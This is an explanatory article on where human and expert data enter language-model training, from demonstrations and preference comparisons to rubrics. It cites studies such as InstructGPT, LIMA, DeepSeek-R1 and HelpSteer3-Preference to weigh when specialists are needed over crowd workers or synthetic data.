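# Human Expert Data in AI Training: Which Stages Still Require People, and Why

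## What is expert data, and where do people enter the making of a model?

Expert data is material that people with specialist knowledge produce to train or test an AI model. A physician might write a good answer to a question about drug doses, or a lawyer might mark the better of two versions of a contract clause. Experts do only part of the human work behind language models, the systems that run assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some of the most influential work came from people who were not hired for specialist knowledge.

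Developers build a language model in stages. People write at one stage, choose between answers at another, and do nothing at a third, so the case for using people, and experts in particular, differs by stage.

### From raw text to a finished assistant

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The developer feeds a neural network an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts the network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). The result is a base model, which *Controllable AI* (2026) describes as fluent and broadly knowledgeable but not yet adapted to any particular task. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B is given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It responds with George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, some calendar entries and a treaty on plant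 varieties.

People wrote most of what a base model learns from, but they wrote it for readers, as books, news or code. The developer's own work at this stage is collecting and cleaning that material. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on a reasoning model, describes 30 trillion tokens of public and licensed human-generated material, from which the team tried to remove anything an AI had written.

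Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next, and it is the first stage where people can produce training data specifically for the model. A person takes a request and writes the answer that a good assistant would give. The request and answer together are called a demonstration, which the model learns to imitate through the same next-token prediction as before, on a far smaller set of examples. Researchers disagree about how much this stage contributes. *Controllable AI* describes it as drawing out and formatting abilities that the base model already has, while *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a full account of one training recipe from Amazon, treats it as a stage that builds capability. This disagreement affects whom to hire, because a careful writer may be enough if demonstrations mostly teach form, but the writer has to know the subject if they teach substance.

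Next, a person judges two or more answers to the same request by marking which is better, without writing one. The developer uses many of these preference comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. During reinforcement learning, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). No person needs to read the answers generated during reinforcement learning, which makes the method affordable but also lets a labeller's mistake spread to requests the labeller never saw.

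A reward can also come from a program that compares the answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution, or runs a test on a piece of code. The resulting score is called a verifiable reward, and people contribute the problem and its solution, or the test. For an open-ended request, people can write a rubric, a list of separate criteria for that request, and a judge model (a language model that grades answers) applies it. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this approach depends strongly on the quality of the grader.

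Finally, red-teaming is a search for harmful or unsafe behaviour before others find it. A red-teamer produces a successful attack, which may be a single prompt or a whole conversation, and a record of what the model did wrong. This work can take place throughout development, as it did at Microsoft AI, which used both internal and independent testing to fix weaknesses before release.

### InstructGPT, the early worked case

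The clearest record of people at work in such a pipeline is still a 2022 paper by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. It describes how OpenAI turned its base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The team fine-tuned the model on demonstrations, trained a reward model on rankings, then optimised the fine-tuned model against the reward model. The training sets were small by present standards.

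| Step | Prompts from labellers | Prompts from customers | What labellers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of four to nine answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Even the figure of 12,725 demonstration prompts overstates how much the labellers wrote. They sometimes wrote one general instruction with several worked examples, and the researchers made several training items from it by drawing different examples each time. The answers were also short, averaging 38 tokens (perhaps thirty words) for prompts the labellers made up and 88 tokens for prompts customers typed into OpenAI's test interface.

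Ranking produced many comparisons from each prompt. A labeller rated each answer from 1 to 7, ticked boxes for faults such as invented facts or harmful advice, and then ranked the whole set. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so 33,207 prompts yielded between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, minus ties, which the team dropped. To save money, the team had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each.

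In the third step the model produced an answer *y* to a request *x* and received

reward = r(x, y) − β log [ π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ]

Here r is the reward model's score, π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, and π_SFT(y | x) is the probability under the fine-tuned model it started from. The second term, with β set at 0.02, penalises the model for drifting from that starting point in pursuit of a high score. The main version of InstructGPT also mixed in some pretraining text, because without it the model got worse at standard language tests. Training ran for 256,000 answers, and the labellers scored none of them.

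About 40 contractors did the labelling. OpenAI found them through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and chose them with a screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and researchers measured how often the candidates' labels matched their own. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate requests, which the researchers marked out of 7, and named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to spot offensive speech. The soft cutoffs were 75% agreement on the labels and 6 out of 7 for the replies. The test did not cover knowledge of medicine, law or any other subject. Of the 19 contractors who answered a later survey, about half had an undergraduate degree as their highest qualification, just over a third had a master's, and none had a doctorate. The general instruction to contractors was to skip any item that required expertise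 they lacked.

Labellers preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of the equally large GPT-3 85% of the time, and they even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) to GPT-3 with 175 billion. To check whether the model had merely picked up the tastes of its own judges, Ouyang and colleagues used a separate group of contractors who had produced no training data and taken no screening test. That group favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate. But the requests were mostly everyday ones. The labellers classed about 57% of them as generating text or brainstorming, where a sense of what reads well helps a lot in judging an answer. The result is much weaker evidence about requests where a fluent answer can be wrong in ways that only a specialist would notice.

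### What later pipelines added

RLHF is now one component among several. Lambert divides current post-training (everything after pretraining) into supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this kind of training, developers often skip preference tuning when they work on reasoning and on agents (models that carry out tasks with tools), where an automatic check can supply the reward.

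Rufus-Air shows how small the human part of training can be. Chang and colleagues started with a public base model, GLM-4.5-Air-Base, and trained it in eight stages: supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning for reasoning, for coding and for following instructions, then three stages of tool use, and finally RLHF. They put the rewards that are hardest to cheat, such as known answers and software tests, near the beginning. Instruction following also came early, even though a judge model graded it against a rubric, because the model already had the basic skill and the judge had little room for error. RLHF came last because its preference-based reward is the easiest to exploit.

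The Rufus-Air team commissioned no new human annotation. The nine million fine-tuning examples came from 17 public datasets, several of which contain answers from other language models, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation, and Rufus-Air relies on it indirectly through these datasets. The finished model beat the official assistant built on the same base on every reported benchmark except a test of creative writing, where it won 53.0% of comparisons against the official model's 60.3%. The two models differ in too many other ways for this one score to show whether a lack of human taste caused the gap.

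Microsoft AI, by contrast, avoided distillation from other companies' models when it trained MAI-Thinking-1, on the principle that a model should learn its capabilities rather than inherit them. It did train the model partly on human preferences. According to its announcement, *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1*, it kept these because they are a direct sign of whether a gain on a benchmark makes the model better to use.

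### Four jobs

People do four jobs across all the stages of making a model: they show how a task is done, judge answers, define what counts as good, and check the finished model. A list of stages can hide these jobs because it is a list of training methods.

At OpenAI, contractors did the showing and judging, and much of the checking. The researchers did the defining by writing the labelling instructions and settling hard cases in a shared chat room. Every label depends on this work, although it produces none itself. The researchers told contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling training data, but reversed that priority for the final evaluation. A contractor could therefore have ranked the same two answers differently under the two sets of instructions and been correct both times.

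A rubric puts the definition of a good answer in writing, so a developer can buy it. *Autorubric* (2026), which presents software for grading with rubrics, includes a small training experiment on 402 requests, with an average of 7.44 expert-curated criteria per request. A Google model did all the judging during training, for about $12 over 50 training steps. On the 81 requests held back for checking, the number of answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30. So "people are still in the loop" may mean that people wrote the criteria and a machine did the judging, without any person seeing an answer.

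Checking includes red-teaming and simpler work, such as the side-by-side evaluations in which Microsoft AI had people compare its model with competitors. These judgements look just like preference comparisons, but developers use them to find out whether the training succeeded. A score from the judge model that supplied the training reward would be poor evidence of that.

### Crowd workers, trained generalists and experts

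The people fall into roughly three grades. A crowd worker is a paid annotator recruited without regard to training in the subject. A generalist trained for the project has no credential in the subject but has passed some screening and follows detailed instructions, often with researchers available to answer questions. The InstructGPT contractors were generalists of this kind. A domain expert has a degree, a licence or work experience in the subject of the answers.

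Which grade of annotator to hire depends on what the judgement is for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Sometimes annotators stand in for the designers and should answer as the designers would, so the right recruits are people who agree with the designers. OpenAI's screening test selected for this agreement. Sometimes their answers are evidence about a fact, such as whether a statement is true, so they need to know the subject. And sometimes annotators have a say because they represent the public, in which case a random sample is more suitable than a panel of specialists. Coyne contrasts OpenAI's procedure with an early project at Anthropic, which mostly let its crowd workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and did not filter them by agreement. On this account, the case for domain experts is strong for questions of fact and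 weak for questions of taste or public standards. A single medical answer can raise both kinds of question, such as whether the dose is right and whether the tone is kind.

The meaning of "expert" varies between studies. Ouyang and colleagues counted the ability to read the language of the prompt as a kind of expertise that a labeller might lack. The experts in *Autorubric* curated criteria for following complicated written instructions, a skill for which there is no professional license. A result about experts in one study may not apply to another, so it helps to check who the experts were first.

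### Three meanings of "requires people"

"This stage requires people" can mean that nothing else can do the work. One successful pipeline without people disproves that claim, and Rufus-Air does so for new annotation, at least for a competitive open model of its size. It does not show that a model can be made without any human work, since public datasets and known solutions also depend on earlier human work.

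The claim can also mean that people do the work better than machines for the same cost. That is a question of degree, and only a comparison of human and machine-made data, using the same model and budget, can answer it. If the claim is about experts, the comparison also needs a group of generalists.

Or it can mean simply that developers still pay for it, which they plainly do. Lambert describes a large industry of companies that provide RLHF and related training as a service, and Microsoft AI chose to use human preferences when it could have tried a judge model. This spending shows what developers believe, perhaps based on private test results, but it could equally reflect caution or habit. Companies that sell expert data have an interest in blurring the difference between a market for their product and a need for it. A vendor that reports how much a model improved after training on its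 experts' work has shown that the data helped, but only a direct comparison could show whether cheaper annotators or another model would have produced the same improvement.

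## How many human-written demonstrations does supervised fine-tuning need?

Published recipes for supervised fine-tuning use anywhere from 78 demonstrations to nine million (for Rufus-Air). Small sets work when the model already has most of the ability the developer wants. In many recent recipes, large and small, a stronger model wrote the answers, so the size of a set is a poor guide to how much people wrote.

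### What imitation changes in a model

For a request x and its demonstration y, training adjusts the model's parameters to lower

loss = − Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the t-th token of the demonstration, and π is the probability the model assigns to that token, given the request and the earlier part of the answer. The loss falls as the demonstration becomes more probable. The sum usually covers only the answer. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023), for example, describes giving the request's tokens no weight, so that the chat model was trained only to produce answers.

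When asked how to bring down a fever, a base model may produce good advice, a list of similar questions or a forum argument, because all of these follow such questions on the web. Training on a demonstration makes the good advice more likely. It also makes helpful answers more likely for requests that no demonstration covers, because the same parameters handle every request. Facts carry over much less; an example with the right dose of one drug teaches the model almost nothing about the dose of another. A small set of demonstrations can therefore be enough to teach a manner of answering, but it is a poor way to supply knowledge that the base model lacks.

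*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which formats to use with people. If that is right, a fairly small set of examples should be enough.

### LIMA and Llama 2

To test the hypothesis, Zhou and colleagues built LIMA by fine-tuning Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, with no preference comparisons and no reinforcement learning. Members of the public had already written most of the answers for other readers: 400 came from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow and 150 from a fiction-writing forum on Reddit. Another 50 came from an existing collection of language tasks, and the researchers wrote the last 200 themselves in a uniform tone. Nobody hired a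 specialist, but half of the Stack Exchange answers came from science and technology forums, where many of the writers probably knew the subject and readers had already voted for the good answers.

Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 requests with those of leading assistants of the time. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also beat a model fine-tuned from the same base model on 52,000 examples from Alpaca, an early distilled dataset.

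Further experiments on a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model suggested why. ChatGPT graded the model's answers on a six-point scale. Filtering the Stack Exchange training data for quality and style raised the average grade by half a point when the number of examples was held at 2,000. Using up to sixteen times as much filtered data did not raise it. On the large model, adding 30 conversations to the original 1,000 examples raised the share of excellent replies in live dialogue from 45.2% to 76.1%. Thirty conversations seem too few to have taught the model to converse from nothing.

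As with InstructGPT, this is weaker evidence about specialist requests because the judges were crowd workers and a chatbot. LIMA was also less robust than a commercial product. After training on 13 safety-related examples, it responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive requests, but it gave one user advice on secretly sedating a neighbour's dog.

The hypothesis is harder to defend on tasks with right and wrong answers. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) tested it by fine-tuning models on between 0 and 10,000 examples and scoring them on standard benchmarks instead of by preference. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), critics have found that performance on many tasks levels off only after substantial fine-tuning. That paper restates the hypothesis in terms of the length of the shortest program that can get a given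 performance out of a model. Post-training made the same strong performance available with far shorter programs. So an ability can be present in a base model and still take considerable effort to bring out, which means LIMA's result and its critics' can both be right.

Meta's team also put quality ahead of quantity when fine-tuning Llama 2. It started with public instruction data, then set aside millions of third-party examples in favour of a much smaller set from commercial vendors, whose annotators wrote both the requests and the answers. The team reported that results improved notably, and it stopped collecting at 27,540 examples. It also found that data from different vendors could produce markedly different models, so paying for human writing did not guarantee quality.

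Meta compared 180 handwritten answers with samples from the fine-tuned model and found that the model's were often just as good. It therefore shifted annotators towards preference comparisons, eventually collecting more than 1.4 million. Once a model writes as well as its annotators, it has little left to learn from imitating them. A specialist might stay ahead of the model for longer than a generalist, but Meta did not report testing this.

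### Small sets for reasoning and for agents

In 2025 researchers tried the same approach on harder tasks, and stronger models took over much of the writing.

For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) gathered 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to generate the reasoning and answer for each. They removed the questions that either of two Qwen models could solve, then chose 1,000 from 50 subject areas, favouring those with long reasoning. Training took 26 minutes on 16 processors. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem contest for strong American high-school students, rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3%, or one more problem solved, while training on 1,000 examples chosen at random gave 36.7%.

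An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 answers correct. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones on purpose, because they wanted to teach the process of reasoning. Few buyers would accept that error rate from a human expert. The examples seem to have taught the model to work at length and check itself, using mathematics it already had. (Inserting the word "Wait" whenever the model tried to stop helped raise its score to 56.7%. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, found that the link between longer reasoning and better scores in such models came largely from cutting the reasoning short, but that criticism concerns the technique and not the data.)

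In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) selected 817 problems from a pool of tens of millions. The solutions to these problems came from official answer keys, human experts, AI specialists, and models including DeepSeek-R1. In a separate experiment, they trained a model on 500 past AIME problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1 alone, and it scored 51.5% on the 2024 contest, against 57.1% with the full LIMO set. Most of the gain therefore can't have depended on human solutions.

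The paper's most useful test of whether the ability is already there before fine-tuning was to change the starting model. Fine-tuning on the same 817 examples brought Qwen2.5 to 57.1% on AIME, but Qwen1.5, an older model of the same size with less mathematics and code in its pretraining, reached only 10.0%.

*LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reduced the count to 78 demonstrations, this time for agents that write software and carry out research tasks. Sixty of the requests came from working developers and researchers, and GPT-5 wrote the other 18 from code changes on GitHub. Four PhD students then worked through the requests with GPT-5, retrying each one until it succeeded. The resulting demonstrations include the model's reasoning, its tool use and the students' feedback.

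| Set | Examples | Who or what wrote the answers | Starting model | Main test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 1,000 | Gemini | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 50.0% |
| LIMO | 817 | People and several models | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | 16.5% | 57.1% |
| LIMI | 78 | GPT-5 with four PhD students | GLM-4.5 | AgencyBench | 45.1% | 73.5% |

The two AIME rows show different scores for the same untrained model on the same contest, probably because the teams sampled its answers differently. Small differences in scores between papers therefore mean little.

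LIMI's headline result needs the most caution. It comes from AgencyBench, which has ten tasks. The example request that Xiao and colleagues print, a board game built in five stages, closely resembles one of them. If that request was among the 78 training examples, the training was very close to the test. On seven other coding and tool-use benchmarks, without the team's command-line tools, the average score rose only from 48.7% to 50.0%.

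Counting examples can also mislead. LIMI's 78 recordings average 42,400 tokens each, or about 3.3 million in total, which is over four times as much text as LIMA's 1,000 examples. All three of the 2025 experiments also began with models that had already been through post-training, whereas LIMA began with a base model. LIMI's examples were in addition to whatever GLM-4.5's developers had already used.

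### DeepSeek-R1, with and without demonstrations

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, went further and skipped the supervised stage. The team, at the Chinese company DeepSeek, suspected that human solutions would limit a model, because people often leave out the checking and second thoughts that a learner needs to see.

Their first model, R1-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. It wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program rewarded a correct final result and the required format. The algorithm then scored each answer against the others in its group:

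advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training made answers with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. Over 10,400 steps, accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model's answers grew longer, and it began to review its own work without any demonstrations of how to do so.

But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through. The model was also weak at writing and open-ended questions, because its training had concentrated on problems with checkable answers. The team therefore began training the released model, R1, with a small supervised stage it called a cold start.

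To make the examples for this stage, the team collected thousands of reasoning questions, had R1-Zero attempt each several times, and kept the readable attempts that ended in the correct answer. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a natural, conversational style. A language model then produced more rewrites modeled on these, and people checked its output. The team also used its earlier assistant, DeepSeek-V3, to tidy the formatting and put each piece of reasoning into the language of its question.

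So the annotators were mainly editing solutions that R1-Zero had found and whose results software had checked. The team says its motive was mostly product design, because users find first-person reasoning more engaging. It also concedes that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

Guo and colleagues followed the cold start with reinforcement learning on reasoning, a much larger supervised stage, and a final round of reinforcement learning that added rewards for helpfulness and safety. They scored the model after each step on benchmarks including IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions, and AlpacaEval, which compares its general answers with another model's.

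| Version | Latest training step | AIME 2024 | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| Dev1 | Cold-start demonstrations | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | About 800,000 demonstrations | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on mixed tasks | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

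The cold-start model followed instructions far better than R1-Zero but scored nearly 19 points lower on AIME. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to the small size of the demonstration set. Reinforcement learning then recovered most of the loss. This fits the view that demonstrations mainly shape a model's style, though a few thousand of them can also hurt its performance.

About 600,000 of the 800,000 later demonstrations were correct answers sampled from the model after its first round of reinforcement learning, rather than written by people. The other 200,000 covered work such as writing, factual questions and translation. Many of these came from the data used for DeepSeek-V3, and annotators checked the accuracy of outputs that included newly generated reasoning. The team still used people to create supervised data where it had no reliable automatic reward.

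### Who writes the answers in 2026

Technical reports from 2026 show a similar division of labour, although the human share is seldom easy to calculate from them. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a supervised fine-tuning set drawn mainly from Nemotron, Nvidia's family of public datasets, plus other collected and synthetic material. It lists sources and methods but does not give the percentage of answers written by humans. For agent tasks, the team used a preliminary model to find the decisions that led to failure, then generated similar cases with corrected actions.

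*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is clearer about one part of its data, tasks based on documents of 16,000 to 200,000 tokens. Some of these tasks came from public datasets. A vendor supplied others, and people wrote the rubrics for them. In both cases an open-weights model (one that anyone can download) wrote the demonstrations. It produced several answers to each request, and the team graded them against reference answers or rubrics.

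*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes a general move from human-written instruction data to synthetic data. In one example, Unnatural Instructions, a somewhat noisy machine-generated dataset, gave results comparable to those from carefully produced human data. According to the overview, synthetic data is especially promising in mathematics, programming and games, where answers are relatively easy to verify.

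*Agent-R²* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to office work, where checking is harder. The pipeline started with 10,000 web passages and a list of work activities from O*NET, an American database of occupations. A Qwen model turned suitable passages into outlines of jobs, searched the web for real documents that each job would need, and wrote the instructions and a rubric. Claude Opus 4.5 then did the work. When its result failed a rubric item, the pipeline either corrected the item or had Claude revise the result. This produced 4,000 tasks, 3,000 for supervised training and 1,000 for reinforcement learning.

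The student, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, initially scored 32.4% on GDPval, a benchmark of realistic professional tasks. Its score rose to 45.3% after supervised training and 51.0% after reinforcement learning, compared with 48.0% for a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. No one wrote the demonstrations by hand, but Pan and colleagues used real files because documents written by a language model lack the awkward layouts, gaps and cross-references of real ones. The experiment shows that machine-made demonstrations work for this kind of task, but not whether they match human ones, because it has no group trained on professionals' own solutions to the same tasks.

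In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and synthetic data on equal budgets. They trained three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, first to imitate the preferred answer in each pair and then on the preference itself. They estimated the cost of human data at about $1.30 per example, based on crowd-worker pay, and put synthetic data at one or two cents. In tests of helpfulness, models trained on $200 to $400 of synthetic data reached a high level. Human data became competitive only at $13,000, where it overtook the best synthetic result for two of the three models. In tests of summarising text, human data never caught up with synthetic data. Combining the two did not help.

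Banerjee and colleagues found that up to 769 human examples barely improved their models' helpfulness. This does not necessarily contradict LIMA, which used more carefully chosen examples and a model about nine times as large. Banerjee and colleagues also used a language model to judge quality, and they took their human data from existing preference datasets rather than from specialists writing their best answers. Their result is evidence against buying small amounts of ordinary preference data, but it does not establish how useful expert demonstrations are.

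### The human work inside the teacher

One objection to counting distillation as a replacement for people is that the teacher model learned from people. Its pretraining text came largely from human writers, and its developer may have paid for demonstrations and comparisons, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. On this view, the one or two cents in Banerjee's calculation cover the cost of running the models but not the earlier human labour that made their answers worth copying.

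The objection is right about where the ability came from. A base model can even learn from another model's answers by accident. DeepSeek did not deliberately use synthetic text to pretrain the base model for R1, but Guo and colleagues report that some of the web pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. They also note that the pretraining data included a lot of mathematics and code, which allowed the model to produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to select from. R1-Zero had no supervised stage, but its base model had already seen examples of reasoning during pretraining.

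The next model doesn't necessarily need new human demonstrations, because a developer can reuse earlier human work at almost no cost. Anyone deciding whether to commission more writing therefore needs to consider only the work still to be done. The earlier work still matters a great deal when deciding who deserves credit or payment for a model, and distillation hides that work.

Some demonstrations don't derive from human ones. R1-Zero found its long solutions by trial and error, and these then supplied material for R1's cold start. For R1-Zero, people contributed written text and problems with known answers, but not worked examples of the reasoning the team wanted. This approach depends on a reliable way to check answers. In a subject without one, a distilled model may copy the teacher's mistakes and gaps along with its knowledge, and someone has to know the subject well enough to notice.

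### Can distillation take a model beyond its teacher?

Imitation alone does not train a model to surpass its teacher. With enough data, the loss is lowest when the student gives every answer, including wrong ones, the same probability as the teacher does. The measured results mostly fit this. On AIME, s1 reached 56.7% with extended reasoning, against 60.0% for Gemini. A Qwen model the same size as s1, trained on DeepSeek's 800,000 examples, reached 72.6%, against 79.8% for R1. Even after additional reinforcement learning, Agent-R² reached 51.0% on GDPval, against 72.6% for Claude Opus 4.5. The students may also be smaller than their teachers, so the gaps may not come entirely from imitation.

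If a developer samples many answers from the teacher and keeps only the correct ones, the student imitates the teacher's better work instead of its average. This may have helped DeepSeek, which trained Dev3 on 600,000 reasoning examples from Dev2. Dev3 scored 78.1% on AIME, compared with 74.0% for Dev2. However, Dev3 scored slightly lower on some other tests, and it also trained on 200,000 examples of other kinds.

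Reinforcement learning can take a model past its teacher more directly, because it rewards any answer that passes the check, including one that no teacher would have written. R1-Zero improved on AIME without a teacher in post-training. This matters most to a developer whose model is already the strongest available. There is no better model to copy, so further progress has to come from checks that can distinguish better answers from worse ones, or from people who can still write better answers.

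## Do preference comparisons need specialists, or will a crowd do?

Once Llama 2 could write about as well as its annotators, Meta shifted them towards comparing answers. Choosing between two answers usually takes less skill than writing one, so people can keep improving a model that writes better than they do, as long as they can tell which answer is better. A crowd can judge this when its members make different mistakes, because those mostly cancel out, or when the question is about the crowd's own reactions. Specialists matter most where lay people tend to make the same mistake.

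### How comparisons become scores

Most reward models learn from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry formula, which links the scores of two answers to the chance that a labeller will prefer one of them:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for the two answers. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, and a 2-point lead gives A an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible.

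Suppose that 2-point lead is correct, but one label in five is reversed at random. A then wins about 73% of comparisons, which corresponds to a lead of about 1 point. A is still ahead, and more labels make the order more certain. A majority vote also helps. If three labellers are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time.

Suppose instead that no labels get reversed, but all the labellers like long answers, and B's length is worth 3 extra points to them. B then leads by 1 point and wins 73% of comparisons. More labellers with the same taste would only confirm the wrong order. These labellers agree with each other about as often as the careless ones did, so you can't tell from the agreement rate which kind of error they are making. The shared error also does more harm during reinforcement learning, because the model can raise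 its score just by writing more.

### HelpSteer3-Preference

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of 40,476 comparisons from the chip company NVIDIA, which set different entry requirements for different subjects.

| Part | Comparisons | Entry requirement | Agreement | Extra length of preferred answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | No particular expertise | 0.896 | 8.7% |
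| Science and mathematics | 4,918 | A degree in a relevant subject | 0.894 | 10.6% |
| Code | 8,857 | Work experience in software engineering | 0.897 | 19.4% |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | Fluency in the language | 0.857 | 3.6% |

The requests came from real conversations with ChatGPT, and the answers were generated by 17 other language models. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part. Three to five of them independently judged each pair of answers on a six-step scale, from one being much better to the other being much better, and gave a short reason. They could check facts with a search engine but not use a language model.

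Wang and colleagues then removed any pair for which at least one annotator had said that neither answer was valid. For each remaining pair, they kept the three judgements that were closest together and dropped the pair if those three still disagreed widely. The agreement figures are weighted kappas, which count large disagreements more than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Because the filtering had already removed much of the dissent, the nearly equal figures for generalists and science graduates do not show that the two groups originally agreed equally often.

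The team trained separate reward models on the parts to see what each contributed, all starting from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. It tested them on RM-Bench, which covers chat, mathematics, code and safety, and on JudgeBench, where the task is to identify the correct answer to questions of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

| Training data | Comparisons | RM-Bench overall | JudgeBench overall | RM-Bench code | JudgeBench coding |
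|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General only | 18,638 | 77.1 | 69.7 | 63.1 | 59.5 |
| Science only | 4,918 | 78.4 | 68.9 | 68.5 | 66.7 |
| Code only | 8,857 | 73.5 | 72.0 | 65.5 | 54.8 |
| All three | 32,413 | 79.9 | 73.7 | 69.3 | 66.7 |

The science graduates' comparisons worked about as well as the generalists', with roughly a quarter as many. This doesn't show that one graduate's label is worth four from a generalist, because the graduates judged answers to science questions and the generalists judged answers to everyday requests. Training on science questions may improve a reward model's judgment of correctness more, whoever labels them, and both benchmarks test correctness heavily. The experiment also didn't include a model trained on only 4,918 general comparisons, which might have scored nearly as well as one trained on all of them. Removing the science part from the complete dataset gave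 scores of 77.1 and 70.3, and removing the general part gave nearly the same scores, 77.2 and 70.3.

A clean test would give the same pairs of answers to specialists and to a crowd, then train one reward model on each group's labels. Wang and colleagues did not do this. They argue for specialists by noting that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI still hire them despite having the strongest models, but this shows only that developers think the data is worth buying. The guidelines also required annotators to skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, so the dataset provides little evidence on the subjects where the case for experts seems strongest.

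Here too, annotators tended to choose the longer answer, and they did so in every part of the dataset. Longer answers may often have been more complete, but under the guidelines, length should seldom affect the ranking and the shorter answer should win a tie. The effect grew when the team used the reward model trained on the three English parts to train Llama further. On one benchmark, the average answer went from 1,828 characters to 6,920. When asked for a folk tune in a text-based musical notation, the trained model added a guide to the notation, software suggestions and tips on composing. The model's scores also rose, but they were given by other language models, so they are weak evidence that readers wanted the extra text.

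Wang and colleagues suggest that the general annotators preferred longer answers because many were beginners in the topics they judged and welcomed the explanation. That may be part of the reason, but the science graduates and programmers chose longer answers by an even wider margin, despite their credentials in the subject. By contrast, training on the multilingual comparisons, where the preferred answers were only slightly longer, barely changed the length of the model's answers.

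### Why programmers' labels did badly on code tests

The reward model trained only on programmers' comparisons scored 54.8% on JudgeBench's coding questions, while the one trained on science comparisons scored 66.7%. Guessing would score about 50%. At first sight, this suggests that working programmers are poor judges of code.

Wang and colleagues have a more plausible explanation. The benchmark questions come from collections of programming exercises and test only whether the program works. The annotators also had instructions to consider whether the code had enough comments for a person to follow it and whether it kept to an established coding style. Both are reasonable to want in a colleague's code, but they are a distraction when judging correctness.

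Results on RM-Bench fit this account. In RM-Bench, a pair is easy when the better answer is longer or more elaborately formatted, and hard when the worse answer is. The code-only model had apparently learned to reward length and formatting, since it scored 94.0% on the easy pairs, the highest of any model in the comparison, but 52.2% on the hard ones.

The programmers may have done exactly what the instructions asked. Expertise in a subject doesn't determine which qualities a label should record, so someone has to decide that before labelling starts. Skywork, a developer of reward models, has also found that tools and instructions improve human labels. For code, the sensible division of work is fairly clear, because a software test can check whether a program runs, leaving people to judge whether it is readable.

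### Lay people and experts on the same items

Several studies have had lay people and experts judge the same texts, which avoids the main weakness of the NVIDIA comparison. Most collected ratings or labels instead of preferences, and none trained a reward model on each group's judgements. They show where the groups differ, but not how much those differences would affect a finished assistant.

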